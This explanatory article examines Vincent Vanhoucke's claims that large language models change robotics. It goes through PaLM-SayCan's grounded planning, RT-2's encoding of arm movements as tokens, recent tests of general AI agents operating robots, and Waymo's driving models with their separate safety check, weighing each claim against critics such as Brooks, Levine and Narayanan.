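# Vincent Vanhoucke on what large language models change for robotics

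## Who Vanhoucke is and what robots lacked before language models

Vincent Vanhoucke is an engineer who founded Google's robotics research team and now works at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. Since 2022 he has argued that large language models change what robots can do. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions, draw up plans and write code. Its input and output consist of tokens, which usually represent pieces of words but can also represent other things, including the movements of a robot arm. Vanhoucke thinks these models matter to robotics because they let people instruct a robot in ordinary words and because they hold knowledge from the web that can guide physical action. He thinks robots now lack data about motion.

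Vanhoucke worked on speech and images before robots. His entry in The Org's directory, *Vincent Vanhoucke*, lists jobs in speech recognition at Nuance Communications and visual search at Like.com before he joined Google in October 2007. According to his official biography, Google Research's *Vincent Vanhoucke*, he helped design and launch the company's first large production system to use deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), which powered Google Voice Search. He then worked on TensorFlow, Google's software for building such networks, and on GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network that won the 2014 ImageNet challenge.

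Vanhoucke led Google's robotics research for eight years, according to the speaker notes in OpenDriveLab's *Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Systems on the Horizon* (2025). The team is now part of Google DeepMind. He is a founder and past president of the Robot Learning Foundation, which organises the Conference on Robot Learning. In June 2024 he moved to Waymo. He explained in Wing's *Waymo's Vincent Vanhoucke on Embedding AI into Physical Systems* (2025) that in research he could assume AI was the solution to a problem and see how far it went. At Waymo he has to work out where AI helps and where it does not.

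Vanhoucke preferred learning to programming before he became interested in language models. While he was still at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, he told The Spoon, a food technology publication, that robots should learn "as opposed to being programmed". He thought that vision systems had become good enough for a robot to work in a messy human space, and that the remaining difficulty was connecting what the robot sees to what it does.

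### How engineers programmed robots before 2022

Most working robots were factory arms that repeat a fixed routine, and many still are. An engineer bolts the arm to the floor, builds a holder that keeps each part in exactly the same place, and records a sequence of movements and gripper actions for the arm to replay. If a part arrives two centimetres to the left, the gripper may miss it. Vanhoucke (2022), in *Making robots more helpful with language*, described such machines as "painstakingly coded for narrow tasks".

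Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher who worked with Vanhoucke's team, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a rigidly programmed robot in a tightly controlled factory can be, in a sense, superhuman. He said the gap between robots and people widens in more open environments, where more unexpected things can happen.

Researchers had a more flexible method called classical planning. The programmer describes each action by what must be true before it and what becomes true after it. "Pick up block A" requires an empty gripper and nothing on top of A; afterwards the gripper holds A. Given a goal such as "A on B", a search program looks for a sequence of actions that achieves it. STRIPS, the best-known early planner, stacked blocks this way in the 1970s. The search can find sequences that the programmer never wrote, but it can only use the objects, actions and conditions in the programmer's description.

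In one request in Vanhoucke's 2022 article, a person who has left out a soda, an apple and some water asks a kitchen robot to throw them away and then bring a sponge to wipe the table. A list of recorded positions is useless here, because the person put the things down wherever it suited them. A camera can supply the positions, but the program still needs a way to recognise and grip each object, and a can, an apple and an open glass of water need different grips. The request also doesn't mention a bin or say where the sponge is. The water may need pouring away first, and perhaps the glass should go in the sink.

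A programmer could write rules for all of this, but the next request would need new ones. Cooking dinner is even harder to write rules for. Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* lists what a robot cook would have to take into account in one evening: a rice cooker on a high shelf, a guest who cannot have gluten or dairy, and a substitute for the butter it has just dropped.

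Errors also add up over a long task. Vanhoucke puts the soda-and-sponge request among tasks of eight or more steps. If each of eight steps succeeds 95% of the time, and failures are independent, the whole task succeeds about 66% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds 43% of the time. Factory engineers deal with this by removing variation until each step almost never fails, which isn't possible in someone's home.

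So a household robot needed ordinary knowledge, to fill in what a request leaves out, and many reliable skills. A skill here means a short behaviour that a robot has already learned, such as picking up a sponge. Most of the skills in this example involve manipulation (handling objects with a gripper or hand) rather than moving from place to place.

Before language models, machine learning had made progress on robot skills, but only one at a time. QT-Opt, which Vanhoucke's team published in 2018, taught robots to grasp. Its network used a camera image to estimate how likely a candidate movement was to end in a successful grasp, and the robot kept revising its movement as the image changed. The researchers trained it on more than 580,000 real grasp attempts, and Google Research reports a 96% success rate on unfamiliar objects. It also learned to nudge objects into better positions before gripping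 them. But the training covered only grasping, and it did not help a robot work out that "throw them away" implies a bin.

Learning did not remove the old brittleness either. *From Machine Learning to Robotics* (2021) argued that learned systems shared many of the failings of hand-engineered ones once a robot left a well-defined and often narrow range of conditions. By 2022 robots could already learn, but not broadly, so Vanhoucke's later claims about language models have to be judged against these learned systems as well as rigid programs.

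### Moravec's paradox and the case against it

Vanhoucke used Moravec's paradox to explain why household tasks are so hard. As he put it, in robotics the easiest things are the hardest to program. People have had all of human evolution to master basic motor skills, he wrote, but have "only just learned algebra".

The name comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he observed that computers could play checkers or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to how long each ability has been evolving. Natural selection has refined how animals see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so these abilities are elaborate, and they feel effortless because they run below awareness. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. It feels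 hard because people are bad at it, but Moravec thought it was not intrinsically very difficult. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to automate.

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) used the paradox to sketch which kinds of work will be hard to automate, and called the forecast speculative.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects both the paradox and this use of it. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, he points out that nobody has ever tested it. A test would take a sample of tasks, rate each for difficulty to people and to AI, and plot one against the other. Choosing the sample is the problem, because researchers ignore the countless tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing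 tic-tac-toe, which they find dull. They also mostly avoid the many tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts, because they make no progress on them. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so the paradox appears in the data because of how people chose the tasks.

He also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired, including STRIPS, worked only in closed settings with fully specified rules. Reasoning about the open world needs common sense, which, according to the paradox, is hard for machines. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate faculty that a machine could acquire without the older abilities underneath it. He acknowledges that this part is speculation.

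Narayanan's best evidence against using Moravec's paradox as a forecast is computer vision. Vision was a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012 and 2013. The main scientific ideas behind that breakthrough already existed when Moravec wrote his book. Narayanan argues that robotics could improve in the same way, so the paradox gives false comfort to anyone who expects robotics to stay hard. Vanhoucke knows this history first-hand because he worked on GoogLeNet.

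The objection defeats the paradox as a general law, but it does much less to weaken Vanhoucke's 2022 claim that certain tasks people find easy were very hard to program into a robot. That claim is about particular tasks, so a biased sample cannot make it false. Narayanan himself lists playing soccer as easy for people and currently hard for AI.

Vanhoucke's broader claims depend on the paradox even less. Engineers can measure directly whether an LLM turns a request into steps that a robot can carry out, and whether knowledge from the web improves what the robot does. His claim about data comes closest to depending on the paradox, because it fits Moravec's idea that people move well thanks to experience they cannot put into words. But the claim rests only on the fact that written text rarely records the forces, angles and timing of a movement, not on the evolutionary history.

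### What he has claimed, and when

Vanhoucke's public statements on the subject span the period from the last months before ChatGPT's release to early 2026. Their focus moved from household robots to cars when he changed jobs.

- **16 August 2022.** His signed Google article introduces PaLM-SayCan, a system in which a language model plans tasks for a real robot.
- **March 2024.** In a talk at Nvidia's GTC conference, NVIDIA's *Robotics in the Age of Generative AI* (2024), he credits generative AI with advances in common-sense reasoning, planning and perception, and names an understanding of physical interaction as the "key missing ingredient".
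- **26 February 2025.** He discusses general robot models, simulation and the difficulty of collecting robot data with the investment firm Redpoint, in Unsupervised Learning's *Distinguished Engineer at Waymo Vincent Vanhoucke Unpacks the Breakthroughs and Bottlenecks* (2025).
- **11 June 2025.** At a workshop of CVPR, a computer vision conference, Vanhoucke, in *Foundation models for autonomous driving*, presents the paths of vehicles as "sentences in a new language".
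- **6 November 2025.** He talks to the mathematician Hannah Fry about training and simulating self-driving cars, in Google DeepMind's *Waymo* (2025).
- **January 2026.** In Automated's *Waymo's Vincent Vanhoucke on Embodied AI and Robotics*, he and the journalist Brian Heater discuss embodied AI (AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot or vehicle) and what makers of humanoid robots can learn from the long road to self-driving cars.

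He also writes on Medium, but this account of his views is based on the signed 2022 article and on his talks and interviews.

One of the three claims in these statements is that language is the right interface: a person should be able to ask a robot for something in everyday speech and leave the planning to the machine. But the roboticist Rodney Brooks warns that people who see an AI system do one thing well usually overrate its competence at related things, and an LLM's fluent text encourages this mistake.

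Another claim is that what a model learns from the web carries over into physical action. Vision-language models (VLMs) matter as much as LLMs here. A VLM learns from images and text together, so it can describe and reason about what a robot's camera captures. Google's RT-2, from 2023, also produced the robot's movements. Edward Johns, who directs the Robot Learning Lab at Imperial College London, accepts that these models help robots communicate and plan, but in *How AI could humanise robots* he doubts that LLMs do much for a robot's ability to use its hands.

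The last claim is that data about motion is now the bottleneck. Vanhoucke emphasized something different in his earlier answers to The Spoon, where he said that researchers could in most cases match earlier results with far less data, and mentioned simulation as a plentiful source of data for robots. More data may not be enough. Vuong and Springenberg (2025), speaking for the robotics company Physical Intelligence in *Robotics*, said that a model able to control any robot and perform any task still requires several scientific breakthroughs.

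## Language as the way to instruct a robot and plan its work

In his 2022 article, Vanhoucke argued that a language model should be able to plan a robot's work because language reflects how people put a task together and reason through it, and a model trained on text absorbs some of that. Given a request for "a snack and something to wash it down with", the model can infer that chips and a drink would do. He also made the testable claim that replacing a robot's language model with a stronger one is enough to make the robot better.

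His evidence was PaLM-SayCan, which connected Google's language model PaLM to a wheeled, one-armed robot from the company Everyday Robots. He called it the first system to plan for a real robot with a large language model. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. Vanhoucke, a co-author, advised the project, managed the team and helped write the paper.

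### How PaLM-SayCan chooses the next step

A language model on its own has no information about the room the robot is in. If someone asks how a robot would bring them an apple, it may answer that the robot could go to a nearby store and buy one. That is a sensible sentence and a useless instruction. The model needs grounding, which means tying words to what is present and possible in the robot's surroundings. SayCan grounds PaLM with a loop:

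1. Engineers give the system a list of skills, each with a short label such as "find a sponge".
2. PaLM scores every label. It does not write a free answer. The system computes how probable each label is as the next step in a text that begins with the person's request.
3. A value function, which is a separate estimate based on the robot's current situation, scores how likely each skill is to succeed right now. Roboticists call this possibility of action an affordance.
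4. The system multiplies the two scores and runs the skill with the highest product.
5. It adds that skill to the text and starts again, until the winning label is "done".

As a formula, the score of a skill is

p(label | request, steps so far) × p(success | current situation, label).

The multiplication is based on the assumption that a skill makes no progress on the request if it fails, and makes progress with the probability PaLM gave its label if it succeeds. The product is then proportional to the chance that running the skill moves the task forward.

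In Vanhoucke's example, someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and the language model favours a vacuum cleaner. The numbers below are invented.

| Skill | Usefulness (PaLM) | Chance of success (value function) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the vacuum cleaner | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| Done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

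Using PaLM's scores alone, the robot would choose the vacuum cleaner. The product of the two scores is higher for finding a sponge, because there is no vacuum cleaner that the robot could pick up. "Pick up the sponge" scores badly at first because no sponge is in view. Once the robot has found one, both scores for that skill rise and the robot chooses it next. The real system responded to a spill by finding a sponge, picking it up and bringing it to the person. It had no vacuum skill, so the vacuum cleaner would not have been among its options.

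The value function was partly hand-made. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward) for picking things up, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so its output approximated the probability of success. They used a formula based on distance for going somewhere, treated putting an object down as always possible, and gave "done" a fixed score of 0.1. They also assumed the robot knew where objects were, so "find a sponge" meant driving to a known spot.

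PaLM also needed help, so the researchers included 17 worked examples in its prompt. In a text-only simulation, the system planned 88% of requests correctly with all 17 examples and 10% with none, mostly because without examples it rarely ended a plan with "done". PaLM's score for a step measures how well the phrase continues a text, which is only a stand-in for how useful the step is. Spelling mistakes in a label, or "a" in place of "an", could distort the scores.

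### What the kitchen tests found

Ahn and colleagues tested the robot on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, where it had learned its skills, and in a real office kitchen. The instructions ranged from "let go of the coke can" to long requests such as the one about the soda, the apple and the sponge. Each plan and each video of the robot at work counted as a success if at least two of three judges approved it. In the mock kitchen, the system chose a correct plan 84% of the time and carried out the instruction 74% of the time. In the real kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%, so about a quarter of the correct plans failed when the robot tried to carry them out.

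To test the claim about stronger language models, the researchers ran the same robot with FLAN, a smaller Google model.

| | With FLAN | With PaLM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plan, all instructions | 70% | 84% | 14 points |
| Carried out, all instructions | 61% | 74% | 13 points |
| Correct plan, long instructions | 47% | 73% | 26 points |

The gains of 14%, 13% and 26% in Vanhoucke's article are therefore percentage points. Planning failures fell from 30% to 16%, the halving he also mentions. The largest gain is the least certain because it comes from only 15 long instructions. PaLM planned 11 of them correctly and FLAN planned 7. The robot completed 7 with PaLM and 5 with FLAN.

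This supports the claim that a better language model makes a better robot, but the evidence comes from only two models, which differed in training data as well as size. In a separate test of planning without the robot, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) did almost as well as the one with 540 billion.

Grounding also helped. When the researchers removed the value function and always ran the skill PaLM scored highest, correct plans fell from 84% to 67%. The drop was largest on 11 instructions that depended on the state of the robot and the room, such as when the robot was already holding the object. Correct plans for these fell from 7 to 2.

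The robot could use only the skills it already had, which Ahn and colleagues call the system's main bottleneck. This was clearest with drawers. After the team added skills for opening and closing them, the system planned all 21 drawer requests correctly, but the robot carried out only a third of them. New skills also took a lot of work to add. For the learned ones, operators spent 11 months recording 68,000 demonstrations by controlling ten robots remotely.

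SayCan also had trouble detecting when a skill had failed. Google's next system, Inner Monologue, dealt with this by feeding people's comments and descriptions of the scene back to the language model. Byrne and Tan (2023), in *Google Research, 2022 & beyond*, report that the robot could then replan after a failed step, and that a person could change the request halfway through. They also describe a robot that pushed blocks around a board in response to more than 87,000 different spoken or written instructions, with an estimated success rate of 93.5%. This is good evidence that ordinary language works as an interface, at least for a robot with a narrow job.

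### Brooks's warehouse and Levine's silly mistakes

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the warehouse robotics company Robust.ai, objects that much of robotics doesn't need this interface. He told TechCrunch (2024) that someone had suggested building a language model so that people could tell his warehouse robots where to go, but he thought it would slow them down. The warehouse's software already holds every order as exact data, which the robots can use directly. With 10,000 orders to ship in two hours, the task is to schedule them all together efficiently, and turning them into sentences would add a step without improving the schedule. In the longer extract in Slashdot's *MIT Robotics Pioneer Rodney Brooks On Generative AI*, he adds that the limits on robots are control theory and "hardcore math optimization".

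SayCan's affordance scores don't resolve this, because they help one robot choose its next step and don't reflect other robots, deadlines or the remaining orders. But Vanhoucke's 2022 argument was about robots that help people, and no database records what a person at home will want next. Brooks himself said that speaking to robots may be useful for eldercare in homes.

He told Communications of the ACM that language has nothing to do with the hard problems of robotics, a broader claim that is harder to dismiss. The drawer test supports this, since perfect plans led to a success rate of only 33%. But planning was a real problem too. When the researchers removed PaLM and passed each instruction straight to the robot's learned skills, the robot completed none of the 101 instructions. Matching each instruction to the most similar known command raised the success rate to 9%, all on single-step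 requests. These are weak baselines, and the main comparison did not include a classical planner, so the test shows only that the robot needed some kind of planner and that PaLM was a workable one.

Sergey Levine's objection is about the language model itself. In the same article, he warned that such models make "seemingly silly mistakes" because they are not grounded and so lack the context a problem requires, as when a robot has to open a jar or a pill container. Levine also co-wrote the SayCan paper, and its affordance scores are meant to fix this fault. They address mistakes about what is possible, such as trying to pick up something that isn't there.

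SayCan made other mistakes too. It often stopped too early, bringing one object but not the other, and it had trouble with negation, as in a request for a snack "that isn't an apple". The researchers attributed 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the affordance scores. Having PaLM write an explanation before scoring the skills helped with negation.

An affordance score also doesn't measure whether an action is wise. Anirudha Majumdar, a robotics researcher at Princeton, gave Communications of the ACM the example of asking a robot for a knife. Whether the robot should hand one over depends on the knife, its purpose and whether the person asking is a child. A robot that is good at picking up knives would give that skill a high score in every case. Vanhoucke wrote that PaLM-SayCan was restricted to commands that were safe for a robot to perform. That restriction works for a short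 list of kitchen skills but becomes harder to maintain as the list grows.

### Language models that operate the robot themselves

Researchers have since tried to remove the fixed list. In Code as Policies, another Google project from 2022, a language model wrote short programs that called existing functions for seeing and moving, so it could combine them in new ways. People still had to write those functions, and *CaP-X* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to separate the model's ability from the engineers' help. The paper's own code-writing agent came close to human reliability on several handling tasks without extra training. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) distinguishes direct control, in which the model uses what it observes to produce the numbers for each movement, from both planning over skills and writing code.

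Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks general models are starting to control robots directly. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) compares the model to a puppeteer that uses a robot as a tool, much as it already uses a calculator or a web browser. Isola uses "LLM" to mean agents such as Claude, which also take in images. Researchers used to object that these models were too slow, had poor spatial intelligence and understood too little about physical causes. Isola says these limits are "starting to melt away" with newer models such as Fable and Astra. He accepts that robots with purpose-built software still perform far better. He is interested in how fast the ability could spread, because a model in the cloud could operate any connected robot without new hardware. He adds that hackers might exploit the same connection.

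One of the demonstrations he cites gives only modest support. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models for Anthropic, which makes Claude. When the models steered a simulated robot arm directly through kitchen tasks, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of them. Claude Mythos Preview went from 6% to 32% on a set of ten tasks when it was given a cursor it could move over the camera image to ask what was at that point and how far away it was. The researchers also let the models supervise MolmoAct, a network trained to output arm movements. The models succeeded much more often this way than when they steered the arm directly, but on familiar tasks every model did worse than MolmoAct alone, because the models kept overruling good movements.

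The same team had models control a real four-legged robot. None could steer it through one lap of an office corridor. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a trash can as out of the way and walked the robot into it. Grok 4.1 Fast sent the robot towards a glass door that reflected the table it was meant to find, and the researchers had to stop the robot.

Isola also cites a demonstration of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model. In *VIA*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026) at Stanford tested how well that model can control a robot arm. They gave ordinary software agents a screen showing the scene with a virtual gripper drawn on it. The agent moves the virtual gripper, adjusts it until the position looks right, and then sends the real gripper there. With Astra, the system succeeded in all 60 attempts at six simulated tasks, including one that allowed a placement error of about 8 millimetres. On a real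 mobile robot, it succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts at jobs such as folding a towel, putting a toy in a drawer and wiping a mark off a table. It failed once, when it reached for the stem of a lamp instead of the pull chain, which was the same silver colour.

These agents had no training on robots and no list of skills, so SayCan's main limit has largely disappeared for slow work with a simple gripper. The results also support Vanhoucke's 2022 claim more strongly than his own data did. With the same robot and interface, the success rate in simulation rose from 38% to 73% to 100% across three OpenAI models, and from 43% to 65% to 85% across three Claude models.

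Models score lower on harder tests. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled the 84 simulated tasks in *RobotWorld* partly in response to Isola and partly because picking up and placing objects may be a weak test of dexterity. The tasks include driving, flying, balancing and catching moving objects. With one attempt at each task, Astra completed 16 of the 84 (19%) and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 13. No model completed more than one of the 11 tasks for legged robots. Agents often moved the arm to the right place without noticing that it had lost the object, or stopped because they wrongly thought they had finished.

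The tasks themselves are probably the main reason for these failures. Astra completed only 9 of RobotWorld's 38 tasks for fixed arms and hands, but scored 93% in the Stanford tests. It had no virtual gripper in those tests either, so the missing gripper probably doesn't explain the difference. Slow thinking doesn't explain the failures, since the simulation paused while the agent reasoned. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) also suggests that the tasks matter. Three leading models completed none of its 25 test tasks, and on an easier set their success fell as the robot had more joints to control.

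Speed remains a problem outside simulation, and Brooks's warning about delay applies even more to the new agents than to SayCan. Astra's median RobotWorld episode took 30.9 minutes, including setup and waiting. Hu and colleagues say their system is unsuitable for tasks like catching a ball. Berman and colleagues calculate that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested produced less than one.

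A model can avoid the delay by writing a control program in advance, which then runs at full speed. In simulation, several models that could not balance the four-legged robot by direct commands wrote programs that balanced it for nearly two seconds. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) measured how quickly a model can do such engineering on a real four-legged robot. Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, finished four jobs, such as connecting to the robot's sensors, in under ten minutes. A team of Anthropic staff who were not roboticists had needed 181 minutes with an older Claude model, and a team without AI had needed 361. Opus 4.7 then wrote a program to fetch a beach ball, but the robot got behind the ball and could not steer it back. The staff's programs had also failed at this, though a colleague with more robotics experience wrote one that worked.

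## Robot movement as another language

In SayCan, the language model chose a skill and other software moved the arm. Vanhoucke later made the stronger claim that one model can do both. He holds that a model can learn movement as another language, alongside English or French, and can therefore apply what it learned from the web to physical action.

He made this claim in the Redpoint interview of February 2025, at 35:55 according to TubeGraph, a site that summarises videos automatically. The idea is older than the interview. In *Speaking robot*, Vanhoucke (2023) introduced Google's RT-2 as a model that "can speak robot". Until then, he wrote, a robot's reasoning and movement systems had communicated through "an imperfect game of telephone". RT-2 did both jobs in one network.

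### How RT-2 codes a movement

RT-2 was the first system that Google called a vision-language-action model (VLA), meaning a vision-language model trained further to output robot movements. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) built versions of it from two existing Google models, PaLI-X and PaLM-E. The largest version had 55 billion parameters. Vanhoucke was one of the project's leaders.

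The method makes a movement look like text, so that the network needs no new parts:

1. The researchers describe each small movement of the arm with eight numbers. One says whether to continue or stop, three give the change in the gripper's position, three give the change in its rotation, and one sets how far the gripper extends.
2. They divide the range of each number, apart from the stop signal, into 256 equal bins and replace the measurement with the number of its bin.
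3. They assign a token to every bin. PaLI-X already had a token for each whole number up to 1,000. PaLM-E did not, so they overwrote its 256 least-used tokens.
4. They train the model on camera images, each with a question about what the robot should do to follow an instruction. The correct answer is the string of numbers. Ordinary web images and text stay in the training mix.
5. When the model controls a robot, the software lets it output only valid movement tokens, turns them back into a movement, takes a new picture and asks again.

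For a measurement v in a range from a to b, the bin number is 256 × (v − a) / (b − a), rounded down.

*RT-2*, the announcement that accompanied the paper (Chebotar and Yu, 2023), includes an example of the result. For an instruction about which object might be useful to someone who needs to hammer a nail, the model outputs "Rocks", followed by 1 129 138 122 132 132 106 127. The table below uses invented ranges of 10 centimetres either way for position and 90 degrees either way for rotation.

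| Number | What it controls | Approximate movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continue or stop | Continue |
| 129 | Position, x | 0.1 cm |
| 138 | Position, y | 0.8 cm |
| 122 | Position, z | −0.4 cm |
| 132 | Rotation, x | 3° |
| 132 | Rotation, y | 3° |
| 106 | Rotation, z | −15° |
| 127 | Gripper extension | Middle of its range |

To convert a movement back into a bin number, a movement of 0.8 cm along y gives 256 × 10.8 / 20 = 138.24, which is bin 138. With these ranges a bin is about 0.8 millimetres wide, so the coding loses very little precision. The arm moves about a centimetre, the camera takes another picture, and the model produces the next string of eight numbers, repeating this many times before the arm reaches the rock.

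The movements came from demonstrations that Google had recorded for an earlier model, RT-1, with 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. The web data came mainly from a set of about a billion pairs of images and text. The researchers raised the weight of the robot data until it made up about half of the mix for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E. They kept the web data in so that training on movement would not erase what the model had already learned.

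### New uses for old movements

Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials on real robots. The most useful comparison is with RT-1, a much smaller network that learned from the same robot data but did not start from a vision-language model.

| Success rate | RT-1 | RT-2 (PaLI-X, 55 billion) | RT-2 (PaLM-E, 12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| Unseen objects, easier | 31% | 70% | 84% |
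| Unseen objects, harder | 43% | 62% | 76% |
| Average over unseen objects, backgrounds and places | 32% | 62% | 62% |
| Instructions that need knowledge from the web | 17% | 60% | 40% |

Web data made no difference on familiar tasks but improved results when something was new. The last row covers requests such as moving a banana to the sum of two plus one, or an apple to a cup of the same colour, with some instructions in Spanish, French or German. The robot demonstrations had taught none of this. Individual results rest on small samples. RT-2 with PaLI-X scored 53% (8 successes in 15 trials) at moving a can of Coke to a picture of a named celebrity, while RT-1 succeeded 3 times, presumably by luck. RT-2 with PaLI-X did worse on arithmetic, at 25%.

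The PaLI-X column is safer to rely on because PaLM-E had already been trained on robot images for planning. Some of those images were similar to the test scenes, though none came with movements.

RT-2 was also more than a thousand times larger than RT-1, so the table alone can't show that web training caused the improvement. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a 5-billion-parameter version from scratch on the robot data, and it succeeded in 9% of the unseen conditions. The same network reached 42% when it started from web training, and 44% when the web data also stayed in the mix, so size can't be the whole explanation. The comparison probably exaggerates the value of web knowledge, though, because a network that large is likely to learn badly from a small dataset alone, and the much smaller RT-1 reached 32% without this kind of web training. For the 55-billion-parameter version,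 keeping the web data in the mix raised the score from 52% to 63%.

Vanhoucke's claim about transfer is well supported for recognising things and interpreting requests, but not for movement. Brohan and colleagues state that web training did not enable the robot to perform new motions. Instead, it used the motions in its demonstrations for new purposes. They attribute this to the robot data, which contained too few kinds of skill. RT-2 did poorly at picking things up by a particular part such as a handle, at wiping, at using tools and at folding a towel. In the nail example, it could choose the rock and pick it up, but hammering with it would have been tool use. In tests where a robot pushed objects around a table, the model went to the right object but could not control how the object moved, and a pen rolled off the table.

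RT-2's demonstrations included picking objects up and placing them in receptacles, and it learned from the web that an empty chip bag is trash. Vanhoucke was less precise in his own article, where he wrote that RT-2 had an idea of how to throw away trash although nobody had trained it to do so.

### Driving as a conversation

When Vanhoucke moved to Waymo, Understanding AI's *How transformer-based networks are improving self-driving software* asked whether tokens like RT-2's could control a car directly. His talk at CVPR in June 2025 gave a partial answer. The slides present driving as a conversation, and Vanhoucke compares a vehicle's path to a sentence in a new language because small motions serve as its words and because the path, like a sentence, has to make sense both from one step to the next and as a whole.

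On Google DeepMind's podcast in November 2025, Vanhoucke described driving as a conversation between cars. One car moves forward a little, the other stops, and the first takes that as permission to go. Because the problem has the form of a conversation, he said, "literally the math is the same" as for a language model.

His main example in the slides was *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023), a model that predicts where road users will go. Its vocabulary has 169 tokens, each combining one of 13 values for forward or backward motion with one of 13 for sideways motion. Zero means "the same as the last step", so a car that holds its speed and direction repeats one token. For each half-second step of an eight-second prediction, the model picks a token for every road user, taking into account what the others have just done. It treats road users as independent within a single step, which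 is reasonable because a driver needs at least half a second to lift off the accelerator when the car ahead brakes. MotionLM ranked first on Waymo's public leaderboard for predicting how road users interact, improving the main measure by 6%.

This is strong evidence that the methods of language modelling work for motion. It doesn't show whether knowledge from the web also helps, because MotionLM uses none; its inputs are the road layout, the traffic lights and the recent tracks of the road users. Vanhoucke's comparison with language covers both the methods and the web knowledge, which need separate evidence.

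EMMA (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a Waymo research model built on Google's Gemini, does test the second idea. It takes camera images, the car's recent positions and a route command such as "turn left", and writes the car's future positions as plain decimal numbers. The researchers chose ordinary text over special motion tokens like MotionLM's because text lets the model reuse more of what it had already learned. EMMA achieved the best result to date for planning the car's path on nuScenes, a public benchmark of recorded drives. Asking it to also describe the scene and give its reasons improved the plans further. Whether the reasons came before or after the path made little difference, which suggests that they help mainly during training.

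Hwang and colleagues did not present EMMA as ready for the road. It could not use lidar (laser distance sensing) or radar, it needed more computing power than conventional models, and testing it properly required an expensive simulation that responds to the car's actions. Vanhoucke said on the podcast that such a simulation matters because a model that only copies recorded driving makes small errors, and in a real drive each one carries over into the next decision. He compared this to a chatbot that wanders off topic in a long conversation.

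Waymo handles the computing problem by training a large model that never runs in the car. Vanhoucke described this model as a "teacher" in the cloud, which can be slow and can draw on everything from Waymo's driving records to general knowledge of what an ambulance looks like in Tokyo. Engineers use its answers to train a smaller model for the car. The car doesn't connect to the teacher on the road, because the car's safety can't depend on an internet connection. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes the same arrangement for the models that simulate traffic and identify faults in the car's driving. All of these smaller models derive from one large system, the Waymo Foundation Model.

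### The separate check and the problem of speed

Vanhoucke wants a separate check on the model's decisions. Rules such as "don't run a red light" are concrete, he said on the podcast, and engineers should be able to state them explicitly and guarantee that the car obeys them. That is very hard if the car reasons only in abstract tokens, so the system also produces a concrete description of the objects and lanes around it and of the car's planned actions. A separate layer in the car checks the path the model proposes and blocks it if it would take the car through a red light or risk a collision.

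Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, describes the check as a separate "AI-based" system that enforces physical limits and traffic laws, partly with techniques from reinforcement learning and generative AI, so it is not a simple list of rules. A checker with learned parts can make mistakes, and neither of Waymo's articles gives a figure for how often it misses a bad plan. The check is therefore a weaker guarantee than Vanhoucke's description suggests, but it is still useful if the checker and the driver tend to fail in different situations.

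According to the same article, vision-language models (VLMs) reason well about unusual scenes but are "too slow for real-time control" and lack enough spatial awareness on their own. Waymo therefore runs a fast component alongside a slower VLM. The fast component combines cameras, lidar and radar to handle moment-to-moment driving, while the VLM, trained with Gemini, interprets the scene. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, the fast component may detect only an open lane, but the VLM can prompt the car to turn around or take another route.

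The 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2, running on computers in the cloud, gave one to three commands a second, and the 5-billion version gave about five. That delay was tolerable for an arm picking up cans, but a car at 50 km/h travels roughly 5 to 14 metres in the time the larger model needs for one command. Hardware and models have become faster since 2023, but Waymo was still complaining about speed three years later.

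This is a partial retreat from Vanhoucke's 2023 argument for RT-2, that a single model would keep information from getting lost between reasoning and movement. Waymo's car has two components again, but they now exchange learned numerical codes, not just words or fixed commands. Engineers can also train the whole system together, so less should get lost between the components. Robot makers have also moved to two components. The Gemini Robotics system, discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Gemini Robotics*, pairs a reasoning model in the cloud, which updates its plans every 250 milliseconds, with a smaller VLA.

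Waymo also has a commercial reason to stress the limits of AI models, since it has spent more than 15 years working on everything around them and newer rivals hope to skip that work. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that safe deployment at scale takes more than better AI.

### What to do, but not how to move

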